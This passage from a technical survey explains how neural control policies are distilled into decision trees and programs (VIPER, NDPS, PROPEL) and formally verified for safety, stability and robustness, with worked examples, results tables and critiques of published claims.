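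The solver then searches for a counterexample, meaning a starting state and 40 successors that obey these constraints while the ball never rises. If no counterexample exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many starting states. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so in principle there are 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Z3 can discard large groups of sequences at once, and it took just under five seconds.

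The paper prints this constraint with "or" between the regions, but it should be "and". A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, pointed out that the printed formula is always true, because a state outside a region automatically satisfies that region's rule. The misprint cannot have led to a false proof, because if nothing constrained the ball's motion, a losing game would always be a solution and Z3 could not have returned any proofs.

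Two of the three reviewers also questioned how often a full model is available in practice. Bastani and colleagues argue that most real robots have one, including the walking robot ATLAS. But a robot's model is an approximation. The toy Pong proof is unusual in having no modelling error, because its equations define the game exactly.

### A fault that the network did not have

Z3 first found a counterexample, which showed that the paddle can oscillate from side to side and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. This failure was not apparent from the tree's return.

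Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the imitation had introduced the fault. The network may still lose from other starting states that nobody has checked. A counterexample for a distilled policy may not apply to its teacher, and checking requires running the teacher from the same state.

They studied the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. The first changes the controller by adding a test at the root of the tree, which chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had acted badly. The second changes the game by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 then proved that the player never loses with either repair.

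Another NeurIPS reviewer had asked why a longer paddle was preferable to a better policy, and whether more counterexamples might exist. The new proofs rule out further counterexamples in the repaired systems. The objection to the longer paddle is fair, because engineers can seldom alter a machine to suit its controller, and a proof for the 9-unit paddle does not apply to the 8-unit one. The new root test is the more useful repair, though it depended on a person understanding a 31-node tree. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) automate this step by retraining a tree on the states that lead to the verifier's counterexamples.

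### Ten steps of cart-pole

The cart-pole safety task uses the three-node tree described earlier, which Bastani and colleagues distilled from a network that moves the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. Each action is a push of −1 or +1. The safety property, also described earlier, is that the pole never tilts beyond a fixed limit if all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05.

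They proved a weaker statement. They replaced the nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation, s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t, where A and B are fixed matrices, and checked only the first ten steps.

These changes make the problem small. With two leaves there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of pushes. For any one sequence, the state after t steps is

s_t = Aᵗs₀ + Aᵗ⁻¹Ba₀ + … + Ba_{t−1}

which is a linear function of the starting state s₀ plus a constant. Whether some starting state produces that sequence and also tilts the pole too far is then a question about a short list of linear inequalities. None does, so the pole stays within the limit for ten steps.

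Ten steps is a small part of a run, which in the standard version of the task, as *MoËT* (2019) describes it, lasts 200 steps unless the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The toy Pong proof covered unlimited play because the ball always came back to a state that the proof covered. There is no such argument here, and the cart is supposed to travel to the right, away from the starting states.

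The proof is also limited by its use of a linear model. The true equations contain terms such as sin θ, where θ is the tilt in radians, and linearising replaces sin θ with θ. At 12 degrees the two differ by only 0.7%, and Bastani and colleagues note that the approximation is good while the tilt is small. But the proof does not bound the error, so strictly it applies only to the linear system. Extending it to the nonlinear equations would require adding the largest possible error at each step and showing that the pole still stays within the limit.

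König and colleagues do bound the nonlinear dynamics, and their proofs for cart-pole trees cover at least 92.7 steps on average. None of their trees with a near-maximal return passed the check for all 200 steps, and the proof for one of them stopped after 27. A perfect return is therefore weak evidence that the ten-step result from 2018 would hold for a whole run.

### Stability near the upright position

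A safe controller may let the pole sway forever, as long as it stays within the limit. *Stability* is a stronger requirement. The system must converge to the goal from every starting state in some region around it, called a region of attraction. In cart-pole, the goal is the state where all four variables are zero, with the cart still at the centre and the pole upright and motionless.

Bastani and colleagues found that neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, although both earned the full reward of 200. The reward only required the pole to stay up. The controller also could not apply zero force once the pole was upright, because its only actions were pushes of −1 and +1.

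Bastani and colleagues therefore changed the teacher. A *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard tool of control engineering, computes the best controller for a linear system whose cost is quadratic in the state and the action. This controller is a linear formula for the action. The iterative version, iLQR, handles nonlinear systems by repeatedly approximating them along a planned trajectory. They extracted a tree from an iLQR teacher with a planning horizon of 50 steps. The new tree again had three nodes, but each of its two leaves held a linear formula for a continuous force. It also earned a reward of 200. Unlike a trained network, iLQR needs a model of the system, but any proof of stability needs one too.

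The usual way to prove stability is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V(s) that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. For example, if a system has one variable x that changes at the rate −x + x³, and V = x², then V changes at the rate 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). This is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero, so every trajectory that starts in that range converges to zero. If the system starts at x = 2, x initially changes at the rate +6 and keeps moving away from zero.

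With four variables, the sign is no longer obvious from the formula. Bastani and colleagues used *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which relies on a simple fact: a polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative. Searching for such a sum is a convex optimisation problem, which solvers handle well. The method first finds a candidate V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix, using the linear approximation of the system. It then finds the largest ρ for which there is a function λ(s), never negative, that satisfies

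λ(s)·sᵀPf(s) + (ρ − sᵀPs)·‖s‖² ≤ 0 for every state s

where f(s) is the rate of change of the state under the controller. Wherever V is below ρ, and away from the goal, the second term is positive. The first term must then be negative, which means that V is falling. All states with V below ρ therefore belong to the region of attraction, since a trajectory could leave the set only if V rose. In the one-variable example, λ = 1 and ρ = 1 make the left-hand side exactly zero, which recovers the interval from −1 to 1.

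For the tree, the solver took 3.9 seconds and returned ρ = 3.75, which was enough to certify every state whose four variables all lie between −0.03 and 0.03 (for the pole's angle, 0.03 radians is 1.7 degrees). These states form a box with only 13% of the volume of the box of starting states in the safety task. The proof again used approximate dynamics, this time a degree-5 polynomial, which is much closer to the true equations than a linear model.

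The experiment shows that a tree can copy a linear controller closely enough to be provably stable itself. The iLQR teacher used a single linear formula wherever every variable was within 0.05 of zero, a region that includes the whole certified box. Control engineers could already prove that linear controllers of this kind are stable. The result provides little evidence about distilling neural networks, because no network was involved.

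Bastani and colleagues compared this with an algorithm that checks the Lyapunov conditions point by point. After more than ten minutes, it had certified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. As far as they knew, such enumeration was then the only way to verify the stability of a neural policy. That may no longer be true, since Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, mention work that verifies neural-network Lyapunov functions.

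### Robustness on Atari Pong

The fourth property depends only on the policy, so Bastani and colleagues could check it for the 769-node Atari Pong tree without a model of the game. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it chooses the same action at every state that differs from s₀ by at most ε in each variable. The goal is to find the largest such ε.

For a tree, this means measuring the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. The tests on the path to a leaf are linear inequalities, so the closest state in that leaf is the solution of a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one program for each leaf whose action differs from the one at s₀ gives the distance to each, and the smallest is the one needed. Suppose s₀ is (2, 5), and a leaf with a different action requires the first variable to be above 3.5 and the second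 to be at most 4. Reaching that leaf takes a change of 1.5 in the first variable and 1 in the second, so its distance is 1.5, the larger of the two. If every other leaf with a different action is further away, the policy keeps its action as long as each variable changes by less than 1.5.

An axis-aligned tree doesn't need linear programs, because each leaf is a box and the distance to a box is the largest gap in any one variable. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used this to compute the exact radius in time proportional to the number of nodes.

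Bastani and colleagues tested five random states. The radius varied from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took under 2.9 seconds. With the larger tree that DAgger needed to play perfectly, which had 7,967 nodes, each calculation took 36 to 40 seconds. The results are exact but cover only the neighbourhoods of five states. They also don't show that the action is good, because a policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust but loses every match.

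For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a leading verifier for neural networks at the time, at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex can only check a given radius ε, so each of these times covers four runs that narrowed the radius down to within 0.1. The tree's radius was accurate to within 0.00001.

In this comparison, Reluplex analysed a separate network, not the tree's teacher. That network was trained with policy gradients on the same symbolic state as the tree, whereas the teacher worked from screen images. The experiment therefore compares the time needed to check a tree with the time needed to check another network that plays the same game. It does not measure how much verification time distilling the teacher saved, or show whether the tree is more robust than the teacher.

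The times are now out of date. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. This verifier uses graphics processors to compute bounds on a network's outputs, and it splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose.

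## Searching for programs that imitate a neural policy (2018)

A VIPER tree usually looks only at the current state and has one fixed action per leaf. Hand-written controllers often also add up past errors and react to how fast a reading is changing. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled neural networks into short programs that can do the same. Their framework takes an environment, a small programming language for policies, and a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the form of the programs the search may produce. The goal is to find the program with the highest return that fits the sketch.

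### The language and the sketch

A policy in this language reads the history of a run, not just the latest state. The operation peek(h, −1) returns the latest reading of sensor h, and peek(h, −2) returns the one before it. The operation fold(+, h) adds up recent readings (the last five in the racing experiments). The rest of the language consists of constants, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else.

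Almost none of the programs in such a language can drive a car, so the user supplies a sketch to narrow the search. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch contains one piece of engineering advice, which is to switch between several PID controllers depending on the sensor readings. The search has to find the switching conditions and all the constants.

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller keeps a reading close to a target. The error is the target minus the reading, and the output is

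c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (change in the error since the last step)

The proportional term pushes harder the further the reading is from the target. Under a steady disturbance, such as a slope, this term alone can leave the reading slightly off target, so the integral term adds a correction that grows while the error lasts. In TORCS, the integral term sums over only five readings, which limits this correction. The derivative term resists rapid change, which reduces overshooting.

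A program in the TORCS sketch is either one PID controller or an if-then-else that chooses between two smaller programs. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the latest readings with zero, or joins several such comparisons with "and" and "or". The program is therefore close to an oblique tree with a PID controller at each leaf. Since every PID controller is linear in the recent readings, the program is piecewise linear, and the solvers that work for trees also work for it.

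### A program that drives with two sensors

Verma and colleagues printed the acceleration program that their method found for Aalborg, the harder of their two training tracks. The simulator provides 29 sensors, and the program uses two of them: RPM, the engine speed, and TrackPos, the car's position relative to the centre line. If TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, the target for RPM is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The rest is the same in both cases:

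acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)

Suppose the car is off the centre line and RPM has been 0.38 for a while. The error is 0.02, and the output is 0.0794 + 0.001, or about 0.08, a gentle push on the accelerator. If RPM then rises to 0.39, the derivative term contributes −0.49 and the output falls to about −0.45, although the engine is still below its target. A change within one step affects the output about twelve times as much as a steady error of the same size, so the program mostly smooths out changes in engine speed.

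The central band is so narrow that the car probably spends little time in it, even though the condition looks like a racing strategy of speeding up when the car is well placed on the track. The steering program for the same track is a single PID controller with no condition. It steers TrackPos towards zero, with constants 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. Neither program has information about the road ahead, so the car can react to a bend only after it has started to drift from the centre line.

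### Neurally directed program search

One could search for programs by their return alone, but return varies irregularly from one program to the next, and measuring it takes a lap of driving for every candidate. Verma and colleagues instead searched for programs that act like a neural teacher. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), works as follows:

1. Train a neural teacher, let it drive one lap, and record the history and the teacher's action at each step.
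2. List short *templates*, which are programs with blanks in place of constants, and fit the constants to imitate the teacher. Race the programs that come closest, and start from the one with the highest return.
3. Let the current program drive a lap, look up what the teacher would have done at each step, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Generate neighbouring templates by blanking the program's constants, deleting some of its parts and regrowing them by the rules of the sketch, with shorter templates first.
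5. Fit the constants of each neighbour, and keep the program with the smallest distance from the teacher.
6. Race the new program. If its return is higher than before, go back to step 3. If not, return the previous program.

The distance is the sum of ‖program(h) − teacher(h)‖ over all recorded histories h. Verma and colleagues minimised it with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients. This method fits a statistical model to the distances measured so far and uses the model to choose the next constants to try.

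NDPS borrows step 3 from DAgger and, like DAgger, gives every recorded history equal weight. It compensates for this only by checking the return in steps 2 and 6. Verma and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the starting program.

The method was less successful on cart-pole, which counts as solved at an average score of 195. The network averaged 197.5. The NDPS program averaged 143 with Bayesian optimisation and 183 with an SMT-based solver, which looks for constants that reproduce as many of the teacher's actions as possible. VIPER's three-node tree earned the full 200 on its version of the same task. Good policies can be harder to find in a richer language, even though it can express better ones.

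### Lap times and ablations

The teacher for TORCS was a network trained with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Verma and colleagues compared this network with NDPS and with four versions of the search that each lacked one component. Each search had twelve hours to find a program that could complete the race.

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 lap time | Aalborg lap time |
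|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 54.27 s | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No if-then-else in the sketch | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No teacher | 2:07.09 | None found |
| No new histories from the program's own driving | None found | None found |
| No sketch | None found | None found |

The program's laps took 13% longer than the teacher's on CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, and 45% longer on Aalborg. Neither the version without a sketch nor the version without new histories produced a program that completed a lap on either track. The version without new histories trained only on the teacher's runs, which is the weakness that DAgger was designed to fix. Allowing if-then-else made almost no difference on CG-Speedway-1 and saved about six seconds on Aalborg, so a single PID controller for each action accounts for most of the performance.

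The program also steered more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering actions over a race was 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1, compared with 0.60 for the network, and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.90.

In another test, Verma and colleagues made the RPM and TrackPos sensors fail at random. The program tolerated these faults far better than the network, even though it reads no other sensors, but both controllers still crashed. With each sensor blocked half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the distances were 1,477 and 71 metres. At a blocking rate of 90%, the program drove only 200 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 287 on Aalborg.

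### What Verma and colleagues proved

They did not try to verify the teacher, which had three layers of 600 nodes. Reluplex, the verifier they considered, had been tested only on networks up to 300 nodes wide. They proved two kinds of property of the programs, both about the controller alone.

One is smoothness, meaning that if the changes between the last six RPM readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The printed constants confirm this. In the worst case, the whole change happens in the latest reading, which moves the output by about 0.32, and the target switches between 0.40 and 0.44 at the same moment, which adds 0.16, for a total of about 0.48.

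Verma and colleagues report a similar result for steering, with a limit of 0.11 when the changes in TrackPos add up to less than 0.006. Neither of their printed steering programs satisfies this limit. If TrackPos has been 0 for five steps and then becomes 0.005, the Aalborg program's output changes by 0.005 × (0.97 + 0.05 + 49.98) = 0.255, and the CG-Speedway-1 program's output changes by 0.237. The published limit therefore seems to be a mistake.

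The other property is a bound on the output. If RPM stays between 0 and 1 and TrackPos between −1 and 1, the steering output stays within ±101.08 and the acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03. The steering figure follows exactly from the Aalborg constants, but only if TrackPos jumps from 1 to −1 in a single step, as if the car crossed the whole track at once. The proof has to allow for this because it includes no model of the car. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are not very useful in TORCS, since the simulator clips all actions to fixed ranges.

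None of this shows that the NDPS car stays on the track, which is a closed-loop property. The evidence for that is the test races it completed. Later work on shields proved such properties of programs by combining a model of the system with invariants.

### The dispute over unfamiliar tracks

The program's advantage was clearest on tracks that neither controller had trained on. It finished all four, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues attributed this to the sketch, which rules out policies that fit one track too closely. Similar results on other tasks led to a common claim that programs generalise better than neural networks.

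Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, proposed the simpler explanation that the program avoids crashing because it drives more slowly. The reward in TORCS adds the car's speed along the track and subtracts penalties for moving sideways and for being off centre. The researchers halved the weight on speed and trained new networks with the same algorithm.

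| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious networks | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

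Only networks that had learned to complete their training track were tested on the new tracks. Most of these succeeded, so a neural network can generalise in TORCS, and the original comparison does not show otherwise. The Aalborg results are especially strong evidence against the earlier claim, because the cautious networks were faster than the program on all three tracks.

On the easier track, however, speed does not fully explain the program's advantage on new tracks. The program was 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks and still finished both new tracks in all three of its runs, while about a quarter of the networks failed on each. More than half of the networks never learned to complete a lap of the track they trained on, but an engineer with a simulator can discard those, so they waste training time more than they reduce safety. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that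 NDPS would lose its advantage if it found faster programs for the training tracks, but they did not test this.

Their other experiments suggest that the choice of inputs matters. In Karel, a family of grid-world tasks, earlier networks that saw the whole grid failed when it grew to 100 × 100 cells. At that size, a small network that saw only the neighbouring cells and its own last action scored perfectly on four of the five tasks, but only 0.04 on the fifth. In a parking task, two of 30 programs solved all 100 harder test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the networks solved slightly more on average (18%, compared with 16%).

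Rajabpour and colleagues argue that a fair test of programs should require something networks struggle to learn, such as using a queue. They designed a sparse maze task, for which a language model wrote a correct breadth-first search that works on a maze of any size, while a recurrent network solved about a tenth of the mazes. But the program could look up every wall and the goal's position, whereas the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only the cells around it. The comparison therefore does not fully control for inputs, the same problem they criticize in earlier studies.

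### Larger searches and written programs

NDPS depends on a sketch that already contains most of the solution. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) used a more general language of arithmetic and conditions, in which every expression has a type, such as number or true/false. In each round, the algorithm tries replacing every part of the current program with every small expression of the right type. A replacement can include the part it replaces, so programs can grow over many rounds even though each edit is small. The data again come from runs of both the teacher and the program.

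The test task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. After four rounds, the search found a program that did this by imitating a small neural network:

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(ω − 1 + exp(cos θ)²)))

Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The formula simplifies because the sign function has only two values that matter, 1 and −1. The torque is about −0.91 sin θ when ω + exp(2 cos θ) is above 1, and 0.93 sin θ when it is below. By round 56 the program had grown to 121 tokens and become much harder to read. It resembled the network more closely but earned only slightly more reward. Closer imitation also brought little extra reward for VIPER's trees.

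A trained model can replace the search. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read 64 examples of a policy's inputs and actions and write a formula that reproduces them. The model is small, with 5.4 million parameters, and has no general knowledge of language or code. It was trained on about 450,000 random formulas, each run on random inputs, so training required no neural policies.

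The teachers were small networks that had evolved to control grass-eating agents in a simulated world. On 243 of these agents, the transformer took 0.63 seconds per policy and imitated them more accurately on average than a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes. One of its formulas picks the agent's move by finding the largest of four numbers: the amounts of grass to the left, above and to the right, and the agent's age. If age is the largest, the agent moves down. The formula matched the network on all but three of 512 inputs that Wang and colleagues drew at random, but an agent looking for food sees a different distribution of inputs.

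General-purpose language models can write much longer programs, but most recent work with them does not use a neural teacher. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) divides the work as NDPS does, so a language model proposes the program's structure and an optimiser fits its constants, but the optimiser maximises the return instead of minimising the distance to a network. *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025) is closer to distillation, because the language model writes the policy's structure and the parameters are then tuned to imitate demonstrations.

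In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), the teacher is a language model. It writes a policy and revises the code using the results of test runs, and the system keeps a revision only if the score improves. Across 27 control tasks, the best model's programs had a mean normalised score of 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained with PPO. The PPO baseline was modest, with one training run of at most a million steps per task, and building the programs took 23 hours, compared with about five for PPO. Still, the result weakens one reason for distillation, the assumption that good small controllers are hard to find without a network to guide the search. Earlier that year, *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported that evolved programs earned less reward on average than neural policies.

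Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent the simulator's source code. The agent's programs beat standard reinforcement learning baselines on 15 of 16 tasks where it could test its code. In a separate set of tasks, the agent had only recorded runs and could check its programs against the recorded actions. It did well on mazes, but on simulated walking robots it averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best neural method.

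For one of those robots, the agent's program was a kernel regression, a formula that predicts the action from a weighted comparison of the current state with recorded ones. Although executable, such a program is hardly easier to verify than a network. The TORCS sketch excluded programs of this kind, so NDPS could return only piecewise linear programs, which a solver could analyse. A language model that writes unrestricted code may produce programs that a solver cannot analyse.

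## Alternating neural training with projection onto programs (2019)

NDPS and VIPER imitate a network only after it has finished training, so its training does not favour behaviour that a short program can copy. The program most similar to an excellent network may perform poorly, and less similar programs may perform better. Rajabpour and colleagues call a program class's inability to express the teacher's policy the "representation gap".

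Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, responded by making imitation part of the training. Their algorithm, PROPEL, repeats three steps:

1. Hold the current program π fixed and train a neural network f as a correction to it, so that the combined controller π(s) + λf(s) has a lower cost than π alone. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, keeps the correction small.
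2. Use the combined controller as a teacher, and search for a new program that imitates it, using DAgger.
3. Discard the correction and start again from the new program.

NDPS and VIPER in effect run the projection step once, on a finished network. PROPEL separates the two steps because reinforcement learning for continuous actions relies on gradients, which a program with if-then-else rules may not have. It therefore uses the network to improve the policy, and the program search only has to imitate the result.

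PROPEL is a form of *mirror descent*. Ordinary gradient descent reduces a loss by taking small steps in the direction that lowers it fastest. If the solution must be in a restricted set, the algorithm can step outside the set and then project, which means moving back to the nearest point in the set. Mirror descent lets the user choose how to measure "nearest". In PROPEL, each point is a whole policy, the restricted set is the set of programs, and the distance is the imitation error, usually the squared difference between actions.

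### One round with a one-parameter program

Suppose a controller meets only two states, x = 1 and x = 2, and its action in one has no effect on the other. The best action in both states is 2, but an error at x = 1 costs four times as much:

cost = 4(u(1) − 2)² + (u(2) − 2)²

The programs have the form u(x) = kx, with one parameter k. No such program is right in both states, because x = 1 requires k = 2 and x = 2 requires k = 1.

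A perfect network outputs 2 in both states. Imitating it once by least squares gives k = (1 × 2 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1.2, with a cost of 2.72. The best program has k = 1.5 and a cost of 2. One-shot imitation doesn't find it because least squares weights errors in the two states equally.

PROPEL can start from k = 1.2, where the program's actions are 1.2 and 2.4. A gradient step of size 0.1 adds a correction of +0.64 at x = 1 and −0.08 at x = 2, so the combined controller outputs 1.84 and 2.32. The least-squares fit to these outputs is k = (1.84 + 2 × 2.32)/5 = 1.296, which lowers the cost to 2.33. Each further round closes 32% of the remaining distance to 1.5, and after ten rounds k is 1.494. The correction is larger at x = 1, where errors add more to the cost, so fitting to the combined controller favours that state. A single VIPER-style fit with the two states weighted 4 to 1 would also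 give k = 1.5, but the weights would have to be known beforehand.

If the program search always returns a k that is 0.05 too low, k settles at about 1.34. If the gradient step is also ten times smaller, it raises k by less than the search lowers it, and k drifts down to about −0.06. More rounds do not help in either case.

### The regret bound

Verma and colleagues proved a bound on the average cost of the programs π₁, …, π_T that the loop produces:

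E[average of J(π_t) over T rounds] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

J is the expected cost of a run, as before, but π* is now the best program in the class and T counts rounds of the loop. The other symbols describe three kinds of error:

- σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, which are noisy because they come from a limited number of runs.
- β bounds their bias, or systematic error. One source of bias is that PROPEL computes gradients only for the neural part of the controller.
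- ε bounds the projection error, which is the distance between the program that the search finds and the closest program that exists.

With perfect projection and no bias, the bound shrinks from 0.1σ after 100 rounds to 0.01σ after 10,000, up to a constant factor. With a projection error of ε = 0.01, it never falls below 0.1σ, and halving that floor requires cutting ε to a quarter. However, the errors do not accumulate from round to round.

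If the search finds the closest program, ε does not increase merely because no program can copy the network well. The bounds for DAgger and Q-DAgger, by contrast, directly include the best achievable imitation error. But PROPEL's comparison is weaker, because its bound measures the loss relative to the best program and so does not limit the distillation gap between that program and a network.

The short formula is also too optimistic when σ is small. With some constants left out, the full version in the paper's appendix is

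(1/T + ε)/η + η(σ² + L²) + β

where η is the size of the gradient step and L limits how steeply the cost can change. The first term explains why smaller steps did so much damage in the example: a fixed projection error counts for more when each step achieves less. The short formula follows from setting η to √(1/T + ε)/σ and treating L as a constant. If σ and β were both zero, it would promise the best program however bad the search was. The example has exact gradients and still ends at 1.34, so that reading cannot be right. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives the safer expression √(σ² + L²) in place of σ.

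The bound applies to the average over all rounds, but the algorithm returns the last program. Testing every round's program and keeping the best, as VIPER does, would fit the theorem better.

### The convexity assumption

The proof's main assumption is that the cost is convex in the space of policies, meaning that averaging two policies' actions gives a policy whose cost is at most the average of theirs. The two-state example satisfies this assumption, but driving does not. One policy may safely pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, while the average of their steering angles would take the car straight into it.

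Verma and colleagues say this assumption prevents errors from accumulating in their bound, unlike in some similar analyses. Yet *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) treats policy optimisation as a non-concave problem even with finitely many states and actions (concavity is the equivalent of convexity when maximising a return). Gradient methods can still succeed without convexity. For linear-quadratic control, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that the cost is generally not convex in the controller's gains, but has a property called gradient dominance, which limits how far a policy can be from optimal when its gradient is small. Gradient descent therefore reaches the best controller. That result applies to direct updates to the gains, without projection onto programs.

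The set of programs must also be convex. Verma and colleagues note that allowing random mixtures of programs would make it convex, but PROPEL returns a single program.

Another theorem estimates how many runs the method needs. It assumes that programs change smoothly with their parameters. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) questioned this assumption because the paper's trees and if-then-else programs do not change smoothly. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the noise σ can grow exponentially with the length of a run in the worst case. The theory gives a reason to expect the loop to work, but the evidence that it works in racing comes from experiments.

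### Five tracks and 25 seeds

The main experiments again used TORCS, with a separate controller for each of five tracks. Verma and colleagues repeated the training with 25 random seeds and recorded the best lap of a three-lap race. The neural baseline was DDPG, trained for 600 episodes per track. PROPEL normally started from a simple hand-written PID controller, while NDPS and VIPER imitated a trained network. Each table entry gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of seeds that crashed. A dash means more than half crashed.

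| Controller | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.9 / 0 | 322.6 / 0 | 244.2 / 0 | 340.3 / 0 | 402.9 / 0 |
| DDPG network | 78.8 / 0.24 | 89.7 / 0.28 | 101.1 / 0.40 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.92 |
| NDPS program | 108.3 / 0.24 | 126.8 / 0.28 | 163.3 / 0.40 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.92 |
| VIPER tree | 83.6 / 0.24 | 87.5 / 0.28 | 110.6 / 0.40 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.92 |
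| PROPEL program | 93.7 / 0.04 | 119.2 / 0.04 | 147.3 / 0.12 | 124.6 / 0.16 | 256.6 / 0.16 |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 / 0.04 | 79.4 / 0.04 | 109.8 / 0.16 | 118.8 / 0.24 | 236.0 / 0.36 |
| PROPEL program, started from DDPG | 97.8 / 0.12 | 108.1 / 0.08 | 140.5 / 0.48 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.92 |
| PROPEL tree, started from DDPG | 78.5 / 0.16 | 85.5 / 0.04 | – / 0.56 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.92 |

The one-shot imitations crashed exactly as often as the DDPG networks on every track, including Alpine-2, where both crashed on 23 of 25 seeds. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether these networks were the teachers, and the identical crash rates leave little doubt that they were. The match also suggests that an imitation could finish a race only if its own teacher could, although the paper does not list results by seed.

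PROPEL's programs crashed in at most 16% of seeds and its trees in at most 36%. The programs were also 6% to 13% faster than those of NDPS on the three tracks where both have a median time. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which counts a crash as an infinite lap time. On Aalborg, for example, ten NDPS programs and three PROPEL programs crashed, so the median is the 13th fastest of 15 finishers for NDPS and of 22 for PROPEL.

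### The advantage of a safe start

The hand-written controller was slow but never crashed. PROPEL therefore started with a program that could finish every track, while NDPS and VIPER had to imitate networks that often could not. PROPEL's programs were faster than the hand-written controller, but they sometimes crashed.

In the last two rows of the table, PROPEL starts from the DDPG networks and so lacks this advantage. Its crash ratios match those of the networks on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 and are slightly worse on Aalborg. The low crash ratios on the hardest tracks therefore depended on the hand-written start. On G-Track and E-Road, where most of the networks worked, PROPEL cut crashes by a third or more. Its programs were also 10% to 15% faster than those of NDPS on all three tracks with a median time, so alternation improves on one-shot imitation when the teacher is adequate.

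Verma and colleagues did not compare their method with training a network as a correction to the hand-written controller and then distilling the result once. That comparison would have separated the effect of repeated projection from the effect of starting with a good controller.

Their tests on two classic control tasks provide better evidence for the loop, because there the network succeeded and the hand-written controller was almost useless:

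| Controller | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.6 | −875.5 |
| DDPG network | 97.2 | −132.7 |
| NDPS program | 67.0 | −435.7 |
| VIPER tree | 64.9 | −394.1 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −187.7 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139.1 |

Higher scores are better. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, PROPEL's program scored about 1.5 points below the network, while the NDPS program scored 30 below it. In the pendulum task, PROPEL's tree came within 7 points of the network, while VIPER's tree fell 261 short. PROPEL started from the hand-written controller, which may have helped it explore, but a controller that scores 0.6 cannot account for most of the result.

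One NeurIPS reviewer nevertheless objected that TORCS alone was not enough for an evaluation, and the final NeurIPS decision was a borderline acceptance.

When controllers were tested on tracks they had not trained on, PROPEL's programs recorded a median lap time in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test track, its trees in five, and the DDPG networks in two. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that slow driving explains such results, including PROPEL's, and some of the lap times fit this explanation. For example, programs trained on Aalborg took 201 seconds on G-Track, while programs trained on G-Track took 94.

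### A proof of smoothness

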